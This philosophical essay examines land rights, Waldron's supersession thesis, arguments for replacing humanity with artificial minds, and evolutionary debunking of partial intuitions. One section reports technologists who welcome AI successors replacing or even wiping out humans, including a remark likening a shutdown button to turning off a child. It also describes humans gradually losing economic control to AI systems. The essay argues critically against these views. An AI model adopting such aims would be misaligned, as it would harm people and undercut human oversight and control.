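Locke also thought that labour creates nearly all the value of land. He estimated that a cultivated acre produces ten times as much as a wild one, though he thought a hundred times was closer. On the lower estimate, a man who lives on ten farmed acres instead of a hundred wild ones can "be said, to give ninety acres to Mankind".

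Nothing so far gives a more productive person a right to displace a less productive one. Locke insists that nobody may meddle with what another person's labour has improved. If the woman dug her well and uses all its water, a farmer who could grow ten times as much with it has no claim to any, though he may have a claim to half if that half drains away into the sand.

Locke's theory can be used to justify displacing people only when somebody decides that they are not really using their land. Locke came close to deciding this about much of America. He wrote that a thousand acres there gave their "needy and wretched inhabitants" less than ten acres gave a farmer in Devon. He thought large areas lay waste because they were more than their inhabitants used or could use, and so were still common land.

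In *The Law of Nations, or the Principles of the Law of Nature* (1758), the Swiss writer on international law Emer de Vattel argues that nations are obliged to cultivate the earth, and that "erratic nations" may not keep more land than they need or are able to settle and farm. If every people had insisted on living by hunting, fishing and wild fruit, he says, the globe could not feed a tenth of its present inhabitants. He concludes that because Europeans were "too closely pent up at home", they could lawfully settle land that the Indians did not particularly need or constantly use, and confine the Indians within narrower limits.

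### How these arguments took land from people

Together, these claims let colonists treat hunting grounds as vacant. If the Indians had never possessed most of the country, a colonist who fenced off part of it robbed nobody, and any payment he made was a kindness. Vattel praised the English Puritans and William Penn's Quakers for their "moderation" in buying land from the Indians, as if they had paid more than they owed. The historian Tamar Herzog finds clear links between cultivation and rights to land in Spanish America as well.

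American law also relied on conquest. In *Johnson v. McIntosh* (1823), the Supreme Court had to decide whether Indian nations northwest of the Ohio River owned the land they sold to private buyers in 1773 and 1775, or whether a later federal grant of that land was valid instead. According to *The survival of American Indian* (2025), Chief Justice Marshall defended the federal grant with a history in which European governments gained ultimate authority over the land by discovering it and conquering its inhabitants.

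### Testing the argument from better use

Locke's own proviso rules out much of the displacement that better use is meant to justify. He compares taking land to drinking from a river, which harms nobody because a whole river is left. Suppose ten families of hunters live on 2,000 acres and each family needs 100. Colonists could enclose 1,000 acres and still leave every family enough. Any further acre they enclosed would be land that some family needs, however much wheat they grew on it.

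Locke's figure of ninety acres given to mankind works for a hunter who takes up farming and so needs ninety acres fewer than before, but not for a colonist just arrived from Devon, who was not using any of the hunters' land. When the colonist encloses ten acres, the hunters have ten fewer, and they gain only if he shares the crop.

A Lockean might reply that "as good" refers to a standard of living, not to land. Locke thought that a king in America was worse fed, housed and clothed than an English day labourer, so perhaps a hunter who lost his land and found work on a farm would be better off. But the hunter would have to give up his old life for this, and the argument does not require anyone to ask him whether he thinks the exchange is worth it.

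Locke also says that nobody may enclose common land in England without the consent of the other commoners, because it is the joint property of a country or parish under its laws. An Indian nation with its own rules about who could hunt where would seem to have the same kind of commons. Locke offers no good reason for respecting the parish's commons but not the nation's.

Vattel is similarly inconsistent about who judges what an owner needs. He let the Europeans judge what American land the Indians needed, but in trade he leaves that judgment to the owner. He says a nation should sell what it doesn't need, at a fair price, to others who need it. If the owner refuses without good reason, the buyer may complain but may not use force.

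Immanuel Kant, unlike Vattel, required the owners' consent. In the *Doctrine of Right*, he argues that a nation may settle in newly discovered lands near an existing people if it settles far enough away not to encroach on anyone's use of land. But if the inhabitants are shepherds or hunters who depend on great open regions, it may settle only by contract, and the contract must not take advantage of their ignorance. Kant thus counts moving across land as a way of using it, and makes no exception for newcomers who would use it more productively. Flikschuh (2017), in *Kant's Nomads*, reads the passage as a careful account of how European settlers had to treat such peoples.

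The condition about ignorance matters because much colonial land changed hands by sale, and a sale that requires only a signature can dispossess a people almost as thoroughly as conquest. *Settlement, Return, and the Supersession Thesis* (Waldron, 2004) describes how the British Crown acquired most of New Zealand's South Island from the Maori tribe Ngai Tahu without a war. The Crown paid just over £14,750 for 34 million acres, about a tenth of a penny an acre, and left the tribe 35,000 acres, roughly one for every thousand it gave up. The tribunal that later examined the purchases found that the British had acted unconscionably and repeatedly broken their treaty with the Maori.

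### The lives people have built in a place

Kant's rule protects the hunters' use of their land, but it gives no reason why it would be wrong to move them to equally good land elsewhere. Anna Stilz, a political theorist, reached her answer by thinking about forced removals. In a conversation published by the Carnegie Council, she says that people have rights of occupancy because they have "located life plans", meaning projects, relationships and commitments that are basic to their lives and tied to a particular place. A fisherman whose boat, friends and church are all on one bay cannot carry on the same life on another bay, even one with more fish.

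Margaret Moore distinguishes three wrongs that people may suffer when others expel them: the loss of their place of residence, of their power to govern themselves as a group, and of their property. Someone who pays a fair price for the hunters' land and then marches them to a reservation has put right only the loss of property. Occupancy rights therefore explain why better use is such a poor reason for displacing people, since the newcomers' larger harvest might pay for the land but does not replace the life the hunters had there.

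The review article *Occupancy rights* (2020) objects that Stilz's definition of these rights mainly serves settled peoples and those who move in predictable patterns. It would give less protection to peoples who wander more freely, who are the ones Vattel wanted to confine. Stilz could perhaps allow a life plan to be located in a whole region instead of a village. *A Forward-Looking Justification of Territorial Rights* argues that people can usually carry out such plans without political authority over the land, so a right to stay there does not by itself establish a right to govern it.

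Occupying a place also does not give someone a right to everything in it. If the woman has spent thirty years restoring her marsh, occupancy gives her a strong claim to stay and to have enough water to go on living there, but not obviously to every litre while her neighbours go thirsty. The colonists' great-grandchildren also now have lives in the place where their families unjustly settled.

### Waldron's waterholes

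Waldron imagines several groups on a large plain, where each has its own waterhole and everyone knows there are enough for all. Group G may use its waterhole without asking anyone, and may tell members of group F to drink from their own. One year a disaster dries up every waterhole in the east of the plain except G's. Waldron thinks G no longer has the right to turn F away, and might have to accept rationing, even though it acquired the waterhole fairly and did nothing to cause the disaster.

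The argument works because it was reasonable to exclude the Fs at first only on the ground that they had somewhere else to drink. Locke required a person to leave enough and as good for others when he first takes something. Waldron in effect asks whether it is fair to go on excluding people when there is no longer enough for them elsewhere. Anyone who thinks scarcity affects what people may take will find it hard to explain why it should never affect whether they may keep it.

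Suppose G's waterhole gives 100 litres a day. G needs 40 to survive and uses the other 60 on gardens, and the Fs also need 40. Under Waldron's argument, G must let them have 40, which leaves 20 for the gardens. The argument does not give the Fs those 20 litres as well, even if they could grow three times as much with them. The Fs would have the same claim to their 40 litres if they were too weak to fight or work, whereas Hume's creatures and Gauthier's outsiders would then have none. Waldron's example, the strongest argument considered here for overriding possession, rests entirely on need.

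Hume also thought that extreme need overrides property. He asked whether anyone would call it criminal for people in a famine to divide the bread equally, even by force. But on his account the emergency suspends the rules of justice, so it is unclear what wrong G would do by fighting to keep the Fs out. On Waldron's account, justice itself now requires G to share. This better explains why the Fs may drink but may not kill the Gs for the rest of the water. Kant, who rejected settlement by force, makes a similar allowance in *Perpetual Peace*, where he says a people may turn a stranger away only if it can do so without destroying him.

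Waldron then changes the story so that the Fs invade out of greed while their own waterhole is still full. This is plainly unjust. But if the disaster comes later, the Fs become entitled to share the water they have been stealing. Waldron says the change in circumstances has "superseded" the injustice. The Fs may still owe compensation for the earlier period, but their drinking is no longer a wrong that needs to stop.

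In a further version, the Fs are stranded only because they invaded. If they had stayed at home, they could have reached other waterholes in the west. Waldron accepts that the invaders may deserve less for this reason, but their infant children do not, and many of them would die on the journey west. So an injustice can create the need that later makes sharing just. This is the most troubling part of his view, because it gives invaders a reason to bring their families. The Gs could reasonably demand compensation from the adults, and Waldron says that the Gs must share only until the Fs can practicably move.

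He applies the idea to New Zealand, where the population is about twenty times what it was in 1840 and new technology has transformed what the land can produce. He thinks the Maori are owed apologies and perhaps symbolic compensation, but that simply returning the land to its former owners would ignore how much has changed. Douglas Sanderson's *Against Supersession* (2011) distinguishes this argument from two others Waldron makes, that nobody can know how people would have fared without the injustice, and that entitlements fade with time. The waterhole case does not rely on either of those arguments.

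Patton argues in *Historic Injustice and the Possibility of Supersession* that Waldron shows only that unjust holdings could become just in certain limited circumstances, and that it is unclear whether colonisation in Australia meets them. Waldron does not claim that unjust holdings always become just. Christie, in *Supersession of Indigenous Understandings of Justice and Morals*, quotes his remark that everything depends on which circumstances matter morally and how they have changed.

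The comparison with the waterhole seems weakest here. The Fs would die without G's water. The descendants of colonists need somewhere to live and work, but they do not need every sheep station and forest that their ancestors acquired. They could return land to its former owners if nobody would lose a home or a livelihood, much as G keeps the 20 litres that nobody needs to survive.

The woman's five neighbours would each gain 2 units from her water, but nothing so far suggests that they are in danger, so Waldron's argument does not yet give them a claim to it. If their own wells dried up and they had nowhere else to drink, she would have to let them in, and she could not complain if they broke the lock after she refused. They could take what they needed to live, but they could not make her leave, and they would have to return to their own wells once rain refilled them.

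## Whether a population may be replaced by one that would live better

The woman's neighbours are not allowed to make her leave, but she will die one day and somebody else will have the water. They could ask whether it would be better for the water to go then to people who would live better on it than her own descendants would. The same question arises about the town and about humanity as a whole. Replacement means that one population ends and another takes its place. This need not involve robbing or killing anybody, so the restrictions that have protected the woman so far may not rule it out.

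### Replaceable hens and irreplaceable people

Leslie Stephen, a Victorian critic, remarked that nobody has a stronger interest in the demand for bacon than the pig. Singer dismissed this defence of eating meat in *Animal Liberation*, but took it more seriously in *Practical Ethics* (1979). Suppose a farmer painlessly kills a hen that would have had two more good years, then hatches another that would not otherwise have existed and that has two equally good years. If nobody else is affected, total happiness is the same as if he had left the first hen alone. Someone who counts the happiness of every being, including those that exist only because of the farmer's choice, has no objection to what he did, but someone who counts only beings that would exist anyway will say that nothing made up for the two years the first hen lost.

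Singer was willing to treat animals that can feel but are not self-aware as replaceable in this way. He exempted self-aware beings because they have desires about their own futures. When a hen that has never thought about next year dies, it loses some pleasant experiences, and another hen can have experiences just like them. If the woman dies before she finishes restoring her marsh, her desire to finish it is never fulfilled, and a stranger's happiness does not compensate her for that.

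The exemption needs more defence than this, because a new person will also have desires, and satisfying those might make up for frustrating hers. Singer at one stage answered this by treating desires like debts. Creating a desire enters a debit in a moral ledger, and satisfying it only clears the debit, so a new person's satisfied desires add nothing that could outweigh the woman's loss. But hardly anyone satisfies all their desires, so on this account almost every new child, however happy, leaves the ledger slightly worse than before, and a lifeless universe would be better than one full of people with good lives.

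Singer later found this implication hard to accept, and in his work with de Lazari-Radek he came to treat happiness, not the satisfaction of desires, as the ultimate good. This makes the exemption harder to defend, because if only happiness matters in itself, a happy enough successor could in principle make up for anyone's death. Killing people still frightens the survivors in a way that killing hens does not, which is a strong practical reason against it.

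Even if the exemption stands, it protects only beings that already have desires, and a human who is never conceived has no plans to frustrate. Singer's original view therefore provides a strong objection to killing the townspeople, but a much weaker one to a last generation choosing to have no children and leaving the valley to someone else.

### An argument for stepping aside

Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, argues that humanity should eventually do something like this. He assumes that people will be able to build artificial minds with any morally relevant trait they like, including consciousness, a capacity for love and an appreciation of beauty. He also assumes that the designers could leave out most human failings. Evolution shaped people to survive, not to be happy, so they age, want things they can't have and treat each other cruelly. His argument then runs roughly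 as follows:

1. If people can greatly improve the well-being of future generations at a comparatively low cost to themselves, they should do so, even if this changes who will exist.
2. People will be able to create artificial beings who live significantly better than humans and use resources more efficiently.
3. Resources are finite, so whatever goes to keeping humans alive is not available to these beings.
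4. Humanity could come to an end at a comparatively low cost to the people then living.
5. So, once such beings are possible, humanity should arrange its own extinction and leave its resources to them.

Shiller calls the first premise the Future Beneficence Principle. He defends it by comparing it to a more widely accepted principle, which forbids people to benefit themselves in ways that reduce the well-being of future generations by far more. Most of us think it would be wrong to go on warming the planet for our own economic gain. Yet a policy that affects the whole economy also affects who meets whom, and so who is born. The people who later suffer from the heat would not have existed under a different policy, so if their lives are worth living, the policy has not made them worse off. If the policy is still wrong, it must be because it leads to a future with less well-being than another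 policy would. It is then hard to see why people should avoid a future with less well-being but have no reason to choose one with more.

He adds that almost any large policy has both good and bad effects in the distant future. Someone who counted only the bad ones could hardly approve of any policy.

A critic could answer that there is a natural baseline. Burning more fuel makes the future worse than it was going to be, whereas declining to build better beings does not. Shiller doubts that there is any such baseline when the future depends so heavily on what people choose now. This is a good reply about the climate a thousand years from now, but it is less convincing about a couple who want to have a child in the ordinary way, since continuing to have children seems a fairly clear example of carrying on as before.

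### How little the argument asks for

This proposal is less violent than the word "extinction" suggests. People would have artificial successors instead of children, or each generation would be much smaller than the last. Shiller says that his argument does not justify forcing this change on living people or call for anyone's suicide. The Future Beneficence Principle also applies only if the living would lose comparatively little. He thinks the last humans need not be lonely, since they would have each other and their artificial progeny for company.

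He concludes that replacing ourselves would be "the good and decent thing" for our species to do, but he does not claim that refusing would be wrong. A right to reproductive freedom may entitle people to have natural children, and he would not stop them.

A proposal that leaves the choice to each couple will probably shrink the human population without ending it. If 99% of eight billion people accepted the argument and the other 1% went on having enough children to replace themselves, there would still be 80 million humans. Extinction would require overriding the people who refused, and the argument doesn't justify that.

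The fourth premise is also doubtful. Scheffler, in his work on future generations, argues that people who knew humanity was about to end would lose much of their attachment to the things that give their lives value. A physicist might take comfort in the thought that artificial minds will finish her theory, but that thought is much less likely to comfort a couple who wanted grandchildren. The argument works only if the sacrifice is small for nearly everyone.

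Shiller answers several other objections. If a good life needs obstacles, designers could give artificial beings the right number, and it would be a remarkable coincidence if humans already had that number. Medicine might improve humans instead, but he expects it to be easier to build a new mind without our failings than to remove them from an old one, and even perfected humans would need a lot of land and food. If humans add to the diversity of the world, artificial beings could be more varied, and a small number of humans could remain in a few communities.

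### A hundred swaps

Hong wants to resist replacement. Hong (2024), in *Group prioritarianism*, begins by showing how difficult this is for anyone who judges outcomes only by the well-being they contain. He supposes that the resources needed for one happy human could support ten artificial minds, each with 100 times as much well-being. (These are super-beneficiaries like Vera.) Imagine a possible future with 100 humans, each with a well-being of 1. Swap one of them for ten artificial minds, then swap another, and continue until there are no humans left. The argument is short:

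1. Each swap makes the future better.
2. If one future is better than a second, and the second is better than a third, then the first is better than the third.
3. So the future with 1,000 artificial minds and no humans is better than any of the futures with humans in them.

The swaps are comparisons between possible futures, so nobody dies in them. A few philosophers reject the second premise, as discussed in connection with circular choices about pain relief, but most people would be very reluctant to do so. The remaining option is to reject the first premise, which is true on nearly every standard theory of value.

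| Swaps | Humans | Artificial minds | Total well-being | Average | Sum of square roots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| 1 | 99 | 10 | 1,099 | about 10 | 199 |
| 50 | 50 | 500 | 50,050 | 91 | 5,050 |
| 100 | 0 | 1,000 | 100,000 | 100 | 10,000 |

The last column shows each population's value to a prioritarian who counts each individual's well-being as its square root. These values grow more slowly than the totals, but they still grow with each swap. Even a prioritarian who gave no weight to well-being above the human level would approve of each swap, because it replaces one individual who counts as 1 with ten who each count as 1.

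Priority fails here, even though strong priority saved half the water for the woman in her dispute with Vera. Taking her water would leave her badly off, and a prioritarian cares a great deal about that. After a swap, the human is absent, so there is no badly off person whose claim could have priority.

Critical-level views do not help either. On these views, a life makes the world better only if its well-being is above some threshold *c*. A human contributes 1 − *c* and the ten artificial minds contribute 10(100 − *c*), so the swap is an improvement whenever *c* is below 111. A higher *c* implies that even lives a hundred times better than ours make the world worse, and Hong points out that people who believed this should favour extinction anyway.

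### Better for whom?

Person-affecting views offer a way to reject the argument. On a strong version, one future is better or worse than another only if somebody is better or worse off in it. If existing is also neither better nor worse for someone than never existing, then the ten artificial minds do not gain from the swap and the human who is never born does not lose. On these assumptions, the swap is not an improvement, so the argument's first premise is false.

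The two futures cannot be equally good, though. Hong imagines that one of the new minds, "Super Siri", could have had a hundred times more well-being than she does. That future would be better for her, and so better overall. If the swap had left things as good as before, the future with the improved Siri would also have to be better than the one with no swap. But she does not exist in the future with no swap, so nobody is better off than they would have been in it. The strong view therefore implies that futures with and without the swap cannot be ranked. It gives no reason either to replace humanity or to prefer a future with humans in it.

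The strong view also has trouble with ordinary cases. In an example Hong adapts from Parfit, the present generation can either conserve its resources or exploit them. If it conserves them, its members and the people who come later all have 100 units each. If it exploits them, its members have 110 each, and different people come later, with 50 each. Most of us think that exploiting would be wrong. But nobody is worse off because of it, so on the strong view it does not make things worse.

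On a weaker person-affecting view, whether an outcome is better for someone is one important consideration among several. Someone who holds this view can condemn exploitation because the later people would have had 100 units instead of 50, but can then also approve of a swap because the later beings would have 100 units instead of 1. Shiller raises the same difficulty about the climate, and it is the main reason his argument is hard to dismiss.

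Perhaps a threshold could separate the two cases. We might owe the people who come after us a good life, but not the best life that anyone could have had in their place. Exploiting would then be wrong if 50 units is a poor life, while parents who have an ordinary happy child instead of an artificial one would have met their obligation. This reply seems promising and fits how people usually think about having children. Its defenders would still have to explain why the threshold should be no higher than a happy human life, since beings who routinely lived a hundred times better might reasonably consider even our best years poor.

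Even the strong view protects people who are already alive. If somebody kills a man to make room for ten artificial minds, the man loses the rest of his life, so the outcome is worse for him and better for no one. In practice, the strong view protects much the same people as Singer's exemption did, though it would also protect a hen.

### Giving priority to groups

Hong wants a theory that goes further and implies that losing humanity would be worse. His proposal, group prioritarianism, gives priority to worse-off groups instead of worse-off individuals. He supports it with examples such as a choice between a nature reserve that gives 100 polar bears 5 units of well-being each and a shopping mall that gives 1,000 people 1 unit each but eliminates the bears. The mall produces 1,000 units and the reserve only 500, yet many people would choose the reserve. They might value biodiversity, but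 they might also think the mall would be unfair to the bears as a group.

Let *W*ₕ be the total well-being of humans and *W*ₐ that of artificial minds. The overall value of the outcome is

*g*(*W*ₕ) + *g*(*W*ₐ),

where *g* is a function that rises more and more slowly. An ordinary prioritarian applies such a function to each individual, so the millionth artificial mind adds as much value as the first. Group prioritarians apply it to the group's total, so each further artificial mind adds less. Eventually keeping one more human does more good than adding ten more of them.

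The best division then depends on *g* in the same way that the division between the woman and Vera depended on the degree of priority. If artificial minds use resources 1,000 times as efficiently as humans and *g* is the square root, humans should get 1/1,001 of the resources, or about 0.1%. If *g* is the logarithm, they should get half.

So the theory can keep humanity in existence, but the kind of existence depends almost entirely on the choice of *g*. A tenth of a percent of a galaxy could support a great many people, but a tenth of a percent of the Earth's land is an area about the size of Bangladesh. On that version, Hong is surprisingly close to Shiller, who was willing to keep a token number of humans for the sake of diversity. Anyone who wants humans to have a larger share needs a *g* closer to the logarithm, and an argument for it that does not simply start from how much humans would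 like to have.

### Which groups count

Group prioritarianism becomes ordinary prioritarianism if every individual is a group of one, and something like total utilitarianism if all conscious beings form a single group. Both theories accept the swaps, so the protection for humans depends on drawing a line between humans and artificial minds and treating it as morally important.

Hong suggests that a division between groups matters if it helps explain large differences in well-being, as the division between humans and super-beneficiaries would. He recognises that people could abuse this by inventing groups, such as everyone who is exactly as well off as Bob. He answers that we should decide which groups matter partly by asking whether giving them priority seems right, and nobody thinks Bob's group deserves special treatment. This is a sensible way to build a theory, but it will not persuade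 someone who thinks the distinction between humans and artificial minds is as irrelevant as membership in Bob's group.

With the logarithm, each group gets an equal share, however large or efficient it is, so the division also depends on the number of groups. If there are nine kinds of artificial mind, humans get a tenth of the resources instead of half. If there is one kind of artificial mind and each of 200 human nations counts as a group, humans get 200/201 of the resources. Each side would have a strong incentive to find more groups within itself, much as the woman's neighbours could strengthen their claim by having more children.

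Creating groups would also, absurdly, count as improving the world. Suppose a society has a total well-being of 1,000, whose square root is about 32. If the majority begins to oppress bald people slightly, creating two groups with totals of 500 and 490, adding the groups' square roots gives about 44. To avoid this, Hong says that we cannot compare outcomes containing different groups. He admits the drawback that creating a group through oppression then does not make things worse either.

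The same rule weakens what he can say about replacement. The relevant futures are humans alone, humans living alongside artificial minds, and artificial minds who have replaced humans. The third is worse than the second, because both contain the same groups (humanity existed at some point in each) and the human group does much worse in the third. But neither can be compared with the first. The theory therefore condemns replacement only when coexistence is possible. If people's only options were to go on alone or to create their replacements and die out, it would have no objection to their dying out.

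### Neglecting the masses

Hong finds another case, which he calls "Neglect the Masses", much more worrying. The Few are a handful of extremely well-off royals. The Masses are an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living. A rare resource could either double the well-being of everyone in the Masses or add to the Few a new member whose life is just okay. If the Masses are numerous enough, their total well-being is larger than that of the Few, so the Few are the worse-off *group*. If *g* flattens quickly enough, it would then be better to create the new royal than to help the Masses.

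This does not happen with either of the functions discussed so far. Suppose the Few have a total of 400 units and the new royal would add 10. With the logarithm, adding the new royal is worth ln(410/400), or about 0.02, while doubling the well-being of the Masses is always worth ln 2, or about 0.69, however many of them there are. With the square root, the Masses have an even larger advantage. Hong's result requires a function that flattens faster, such as −1/*W*, but that function would give humans about 97% of the resources in the earlier division, which is probably more than most people who defend giving humans priority would ask for.

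But a small change to the case brings the problem back. Suppose a billion people in the Masses have 1 unit each, and the resource would raise their well-being by 1% instead of doubling it. They would gain 10 million units in total. With the logarithm, this gain is worth only about 0.01, so it would still be better to create the royal, who would have 10 units. A theory meant to help the disadvantaged would therefore favor creating one more aristocrat over benefiting a billion poor people.

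Hong offers two replies. The first is to measure a group's welfare in a way that gives more weight to its average and less to its size once the group is large. The Masses would then count as the worse-off group, which is surely how they would describe themselves. The second is to accept the result, on the ground that humans are the Few compared with insects and the Masses compared with super-beneficiaries, so a theory that always favored one or the other could leave us with nothing. The first reply is more attractive. The second amounts to choosing a theory because it is good for us, and an artificial mind would have no reason to accept it.

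He acknowledges that he treats the wrongness of sacrificing humanity as settled and looks for a theory that fits it. He shows that someone who cares only about well-being can consistently want humans to survive. But the theory gives little reason for someone who starts out doubting that humans should survive to change her mind.

### The argument over AI successors

Some people in the technology industry now defend replacement as a goal. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes an invitation-only symposium at the New York Academy of Sciences in September 2025. Its organiser, the AI market researcher Dan Faggella, wants a "worthy successor", an AI so impressive that people would want it to replace humanity. He compared consciousness to a flame and humanity to a torch that carries it, and asked why we should not pass the flame to something that could carry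 it further. The reporter, Sigal Samuel, met employees of several leading AI companies there. One researcher said he would not mind if no humans survived, because the human spirit would live on in AI systems that had learned from human writing.

Faggella wants to slow AI progress until people can be confident about where it is heading, according to LeBigData's *Et après l'humain ?*. Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award for his AI research, compares AI systems to children. Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* reports him asking whether parents would want a button to turn off their child for doing the wrong thing. Asked whether he could accept AIs wiping out humanity, he replied that he did not think there was "anything sacred about human DNA".

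Sutton's reply would be a good answer to someone who thought DNA was sacred, but it does not address the more obvious objection that wiping people out kills them. The comparison with children also works against him. Parents expect their children to outlive them, and many are glad if the children turn out cleverer or stronger, but they would not accept their children murdering them.

Samuel's own objection is close to Williams's. She argues that value is always value *to* someone, and that humans are valuable to us. The AI researcher Nina Panickssery also appeals to loyalty to her own kind. She prefers humans as she prefers her family, whom she would not want to see replaced by smarter and kinder strangers, and she does not claim that biological humans have some special value that machines lack. She therefore doesn't have to show that a successor would be worse than us, but like any appeal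 to loyalty, her argument gives supporters of replacement no reason to agree.

Jan Kulveit, another AI researcher, has tried to explain why ideas about succession spread. People who follow AI closely may find it painful to think that AI could end humanity, and a story in which that ending is noble or inevitable makes the thought easier to bear. This plausibly explains the cheerfulness at the symposium, but a comforting belief can still be true, so Kulveit's account does not refute the ideas themselves.

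### What would count as a successor

People who want humanity to have successors disagree about what those successors should be. Torres (2026), in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, distinguishes those who want autonomous machines to take our place from those who want "posthumans", transformed humans who might have uploaded their minds to computers. Torres opposes both, and also distinguishes creating a new species from letting it replace the old one. Someone could want to create posthumans without wanting them to replace us, but Torres thinks posthumans would soon get rid of ordinary humans, who would be useless to them and take up resources.

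That prediction assumes that posthumans would keep only what was useful to them. If they respected a restriction on killing and robbing self-aware beings, it would not matter that we were useless to them. But nobody can be sure that they would respect it, and humans who had lost all their power could not stop them from violating it.

The words "humanity" and "extinction" can hide these disagreements. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has used "humanity" to mean intelligent life that originated on Earth. By that definition, an intelligent machine built on Earth could kill every member of *Homo sapiens* without causing human extinction, because the machine would be part of humanity. Two people can therefore agree that human extinction must be prevented even if one is working towards an outcome the other fears. Elon Musk's remark that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be a success for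 a "biological bootloader" is similarly ambiguous. (A bootloader is a small program that starts a computer's main system.) Torres (2026), in *Would the Singularity Foment War?*, reports that many readers took him to mean that machines should replace us, but a bootloader can stay on the computer after starting the main system, so the remark doesn't necessarily imply that humans should disappear.

All of these proposals depend on whether the successors would be conscious. If they are not, they have no well-being, and replacing humans with them would end the only lives in the series that had any value. Shiller accepts that people may reasonably doubt whether we could ever know. Yet someone who simply maximises expected well-being could go ahead even if she strongly doubted that the successors would be conscious. If artificial minds would, if conscious, have 1,000 times the well-being of the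 humans they replaced, a 1% chance that such minds are conscious would still make the expected well-being ten times that of keeping the humans. She would therefore accept a 99% chance of leaving nobody conscious. Anyone who finds that reckless has a reason to resist replacement for now, even if she accepts every step of the argument about value.

### A better future and a right to bring it about

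Even if the successors would certainly be conscious and live better, we should separate how humanity ends from what the world is like afterwards. A machine that killed eight billion people would do something terrible to each of them. Almost everybody agrees on this, including most of those who think the world would be better without humans. People disagree about whether the absence of humans would be a further loss.

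Some people think extinction is bad only because of the suffering and early deaths it involves. They would not object if everyone freely decided not to have children. Others think the missing future would itself be a great loss. Sidgwick wrote that, for a utilitarian, a universal refusal to have children would be "the greatest of conceivable crimes". But he would have regretted only the lost happiness, so he should have had no complaint if happier beings replaced us. People who would miss human music, jokes and families have a different objection, which would still apply if total happiness increased.

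An act consequentialist will say that if the successors' future is good enough, it outweighs even the killing. The arguments for restrictions imply that it would not justify the killing. The five could not take the woman's well merely because they would gain more from it, and it would be very strange if they could kill her because someone who does not exist yet would gain more still. A successor that nobody has created yet has no more claim to our place than the neighbours' planned children have to her water. As with Williams's visitors, nobody would be permitted to kill for a future merely because they were right that it would be better.

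Restrictions on killing do not cover every way humans could be displaced. *The Silent Consensus*, an essay on OpenAI's website whose author speaks only for himself, describes hypothetical companies whose AI systems do research, negotiate contracts and allocate capital better than people can. If human managers only slow a company down, competition gives its owners a strong reason to remove them. As this happens throughout the economy, people could lose control of it without anyone deciding that they should.

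No company in this scenario kills or robs anyone, and some may be doing exactly what their customers want. The people who lose control can still object that others made an irreversible choice about their future without asking them. That objection does not depend on whether the machines would live better than humans. Shiller's argument does not address it, since he never claimed that anyone could make the choice on humanity's behalf.

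## Whether intuitions that favour oneself and one's own can be trusted

Panickssery's preference for humans and the woman's belief that she may keep her water both rest at some point on intuition, a judgment that seems true on reflection and isn't inferred from anything else. Impartialists such as Sidgwick rely on intuition too. Anyone who trusts one set of intuitions and not the other has to say what makes them different. Some utilitarians think the difference is where the intuitions come from.

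### An evolutionary explanation of partiality

In 2006 the philosopher Sharon Street argued that natural selection has strongly influenced what people value. People who cared for their children left more descendants than people who did not, and would have done so whether or not parents really have special reasons to care for their children. If moral truths do not depend on what anybody thinks, it would be a remarkable coincidence for the beliefs that helped our ancestors reproduce to be true. Street concluded that there are no such independent truths. Others use arguments like hers to "debunk" particular beliefs, which means explaining them in a way that removes the reason for holding them.

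De Lazari-Radek and Singer think this works against partiality but not against universal benevolence, their name for Sidgwick's maxim. Bramble (2017), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments and Our Shared Hatred of Pain*, defends their argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Natural selection would have led people to believe that they have more reason to help themselves and their kin than to help strangers, whether or not this is true.
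2. So the fact that it seems true is poor evidence for it.
3. Selection would not have led people to believe in universal benevolence, because anyone who acted on that belief would have spent time and resources on other people's descendants.
4. A better explanation of the belief is that people reached it by reasoning. The ability to reason helped our ancestors solve other problems, and once people have it they may discover some truths that do not help them survive.
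5. So intuitions that support universal benevolence are better evidence than intuitions that support partiality.

Singer and de Lazari-Radek (2016), in *Doing Our Best for Hedonistic Utilitarianism*, illustrate what selection would favour with a joke by the biologist J. B. S. Haldane. Asked if he would lay down his life for his brother, Haldane said no, but he would do it for two brothers or eight cousins. Full siblings share on average half of their genes and first cousins an eighth. A rule for spreading one's genes would therefore tell a person to give up *C* so that relatives can gain *B* only if

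*rB* > *C*,

where *r* is the share of genes they have in common. Suppose that the units in the water case measured effects on the number of descendants. If the five were the woman's brothers, their gain of 10 would count as 5, which is less than her 6, so she should keep the water. If they were her cousins it would count as 1.25, and if they were strangers it would count for almost nothing. She should release the water only if the five were her identical siblings. Few people believe that a person's thirst matters in proportion to the genes they share with her, but many of their intuitions about whom to help follow a similar order.

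### Whether impartial beliefs have a better origin

Crisp (2016), in *Rossian pluralism egoism and pleasure*, replies that rational egoism is no more vulnerable to debunking than universal benevolence. Natural selection would favour something like Haldane's rule, which sometimes requires people to die for their relatives. Egoism requires this only when it serves the agent's own good, and universal benevolence ignores kinship, so neither matches that rule exactly. Singer and de Lazari-Radek answer that egoism is closer to what selection would produce, because someone who stays alive can go on having and raising children, whereas someone who gives things away to strangers usually has fewer descendants.

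They are probably right about that, but few defenders of the woman are egoists. Kahane (2014), in *Evolution and Impartiality*, points out that impartialism includes the belief that a person has *some* reason to promote her own good. De Lazari-Radek and Singer need to debunk the belief that she may give her own good priority. This moderate belief has a more plausible evolutionary explanation than egoism does, so the argument threatens Scheffler's prerogative more than the egoism it was aimed at.

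The third step of the argument is harder to defend. Singer and de Lazari-Radek accept that selection would produce concern for useful partners and for members of small groups, typically of no more than 200. Culture could have extended this concern to everyone. People in large societies depend on fair treatment from strangers, so they have a motive to teach their children to be impartial even if impartialism is false. *The developmental origins of moral concern* gives this idea some support. In that research, older children were less willing than younger ones to exclude anything from moral concern entirely, as we would expect if children learn to be more inclusive than they would naturally be.

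Singer and de Lazari-Radek themselves offer a cultural explanation for partiality. Hooker argues in *Wrongness, Evolutionary Debunking, Public Rules* (2016) that selection cannot explain all of common-sense morality, since most of us would rather give a large benefit to an old, infertile relative than a small one to a young, fertile relative. Singer and de Lazari-Radek reply that universal benevolence also favours the larger benefit, so to test partiality Hooker would have to add a stranger who would gain even more. They suggest that if we still favoured the old relative, it could be because we learned our morality from parents and elders, who benefit when younger relatives put them first. But if self-interested teaching can distort children's beliefs about their families, it can also distort their beliefs about strangers.

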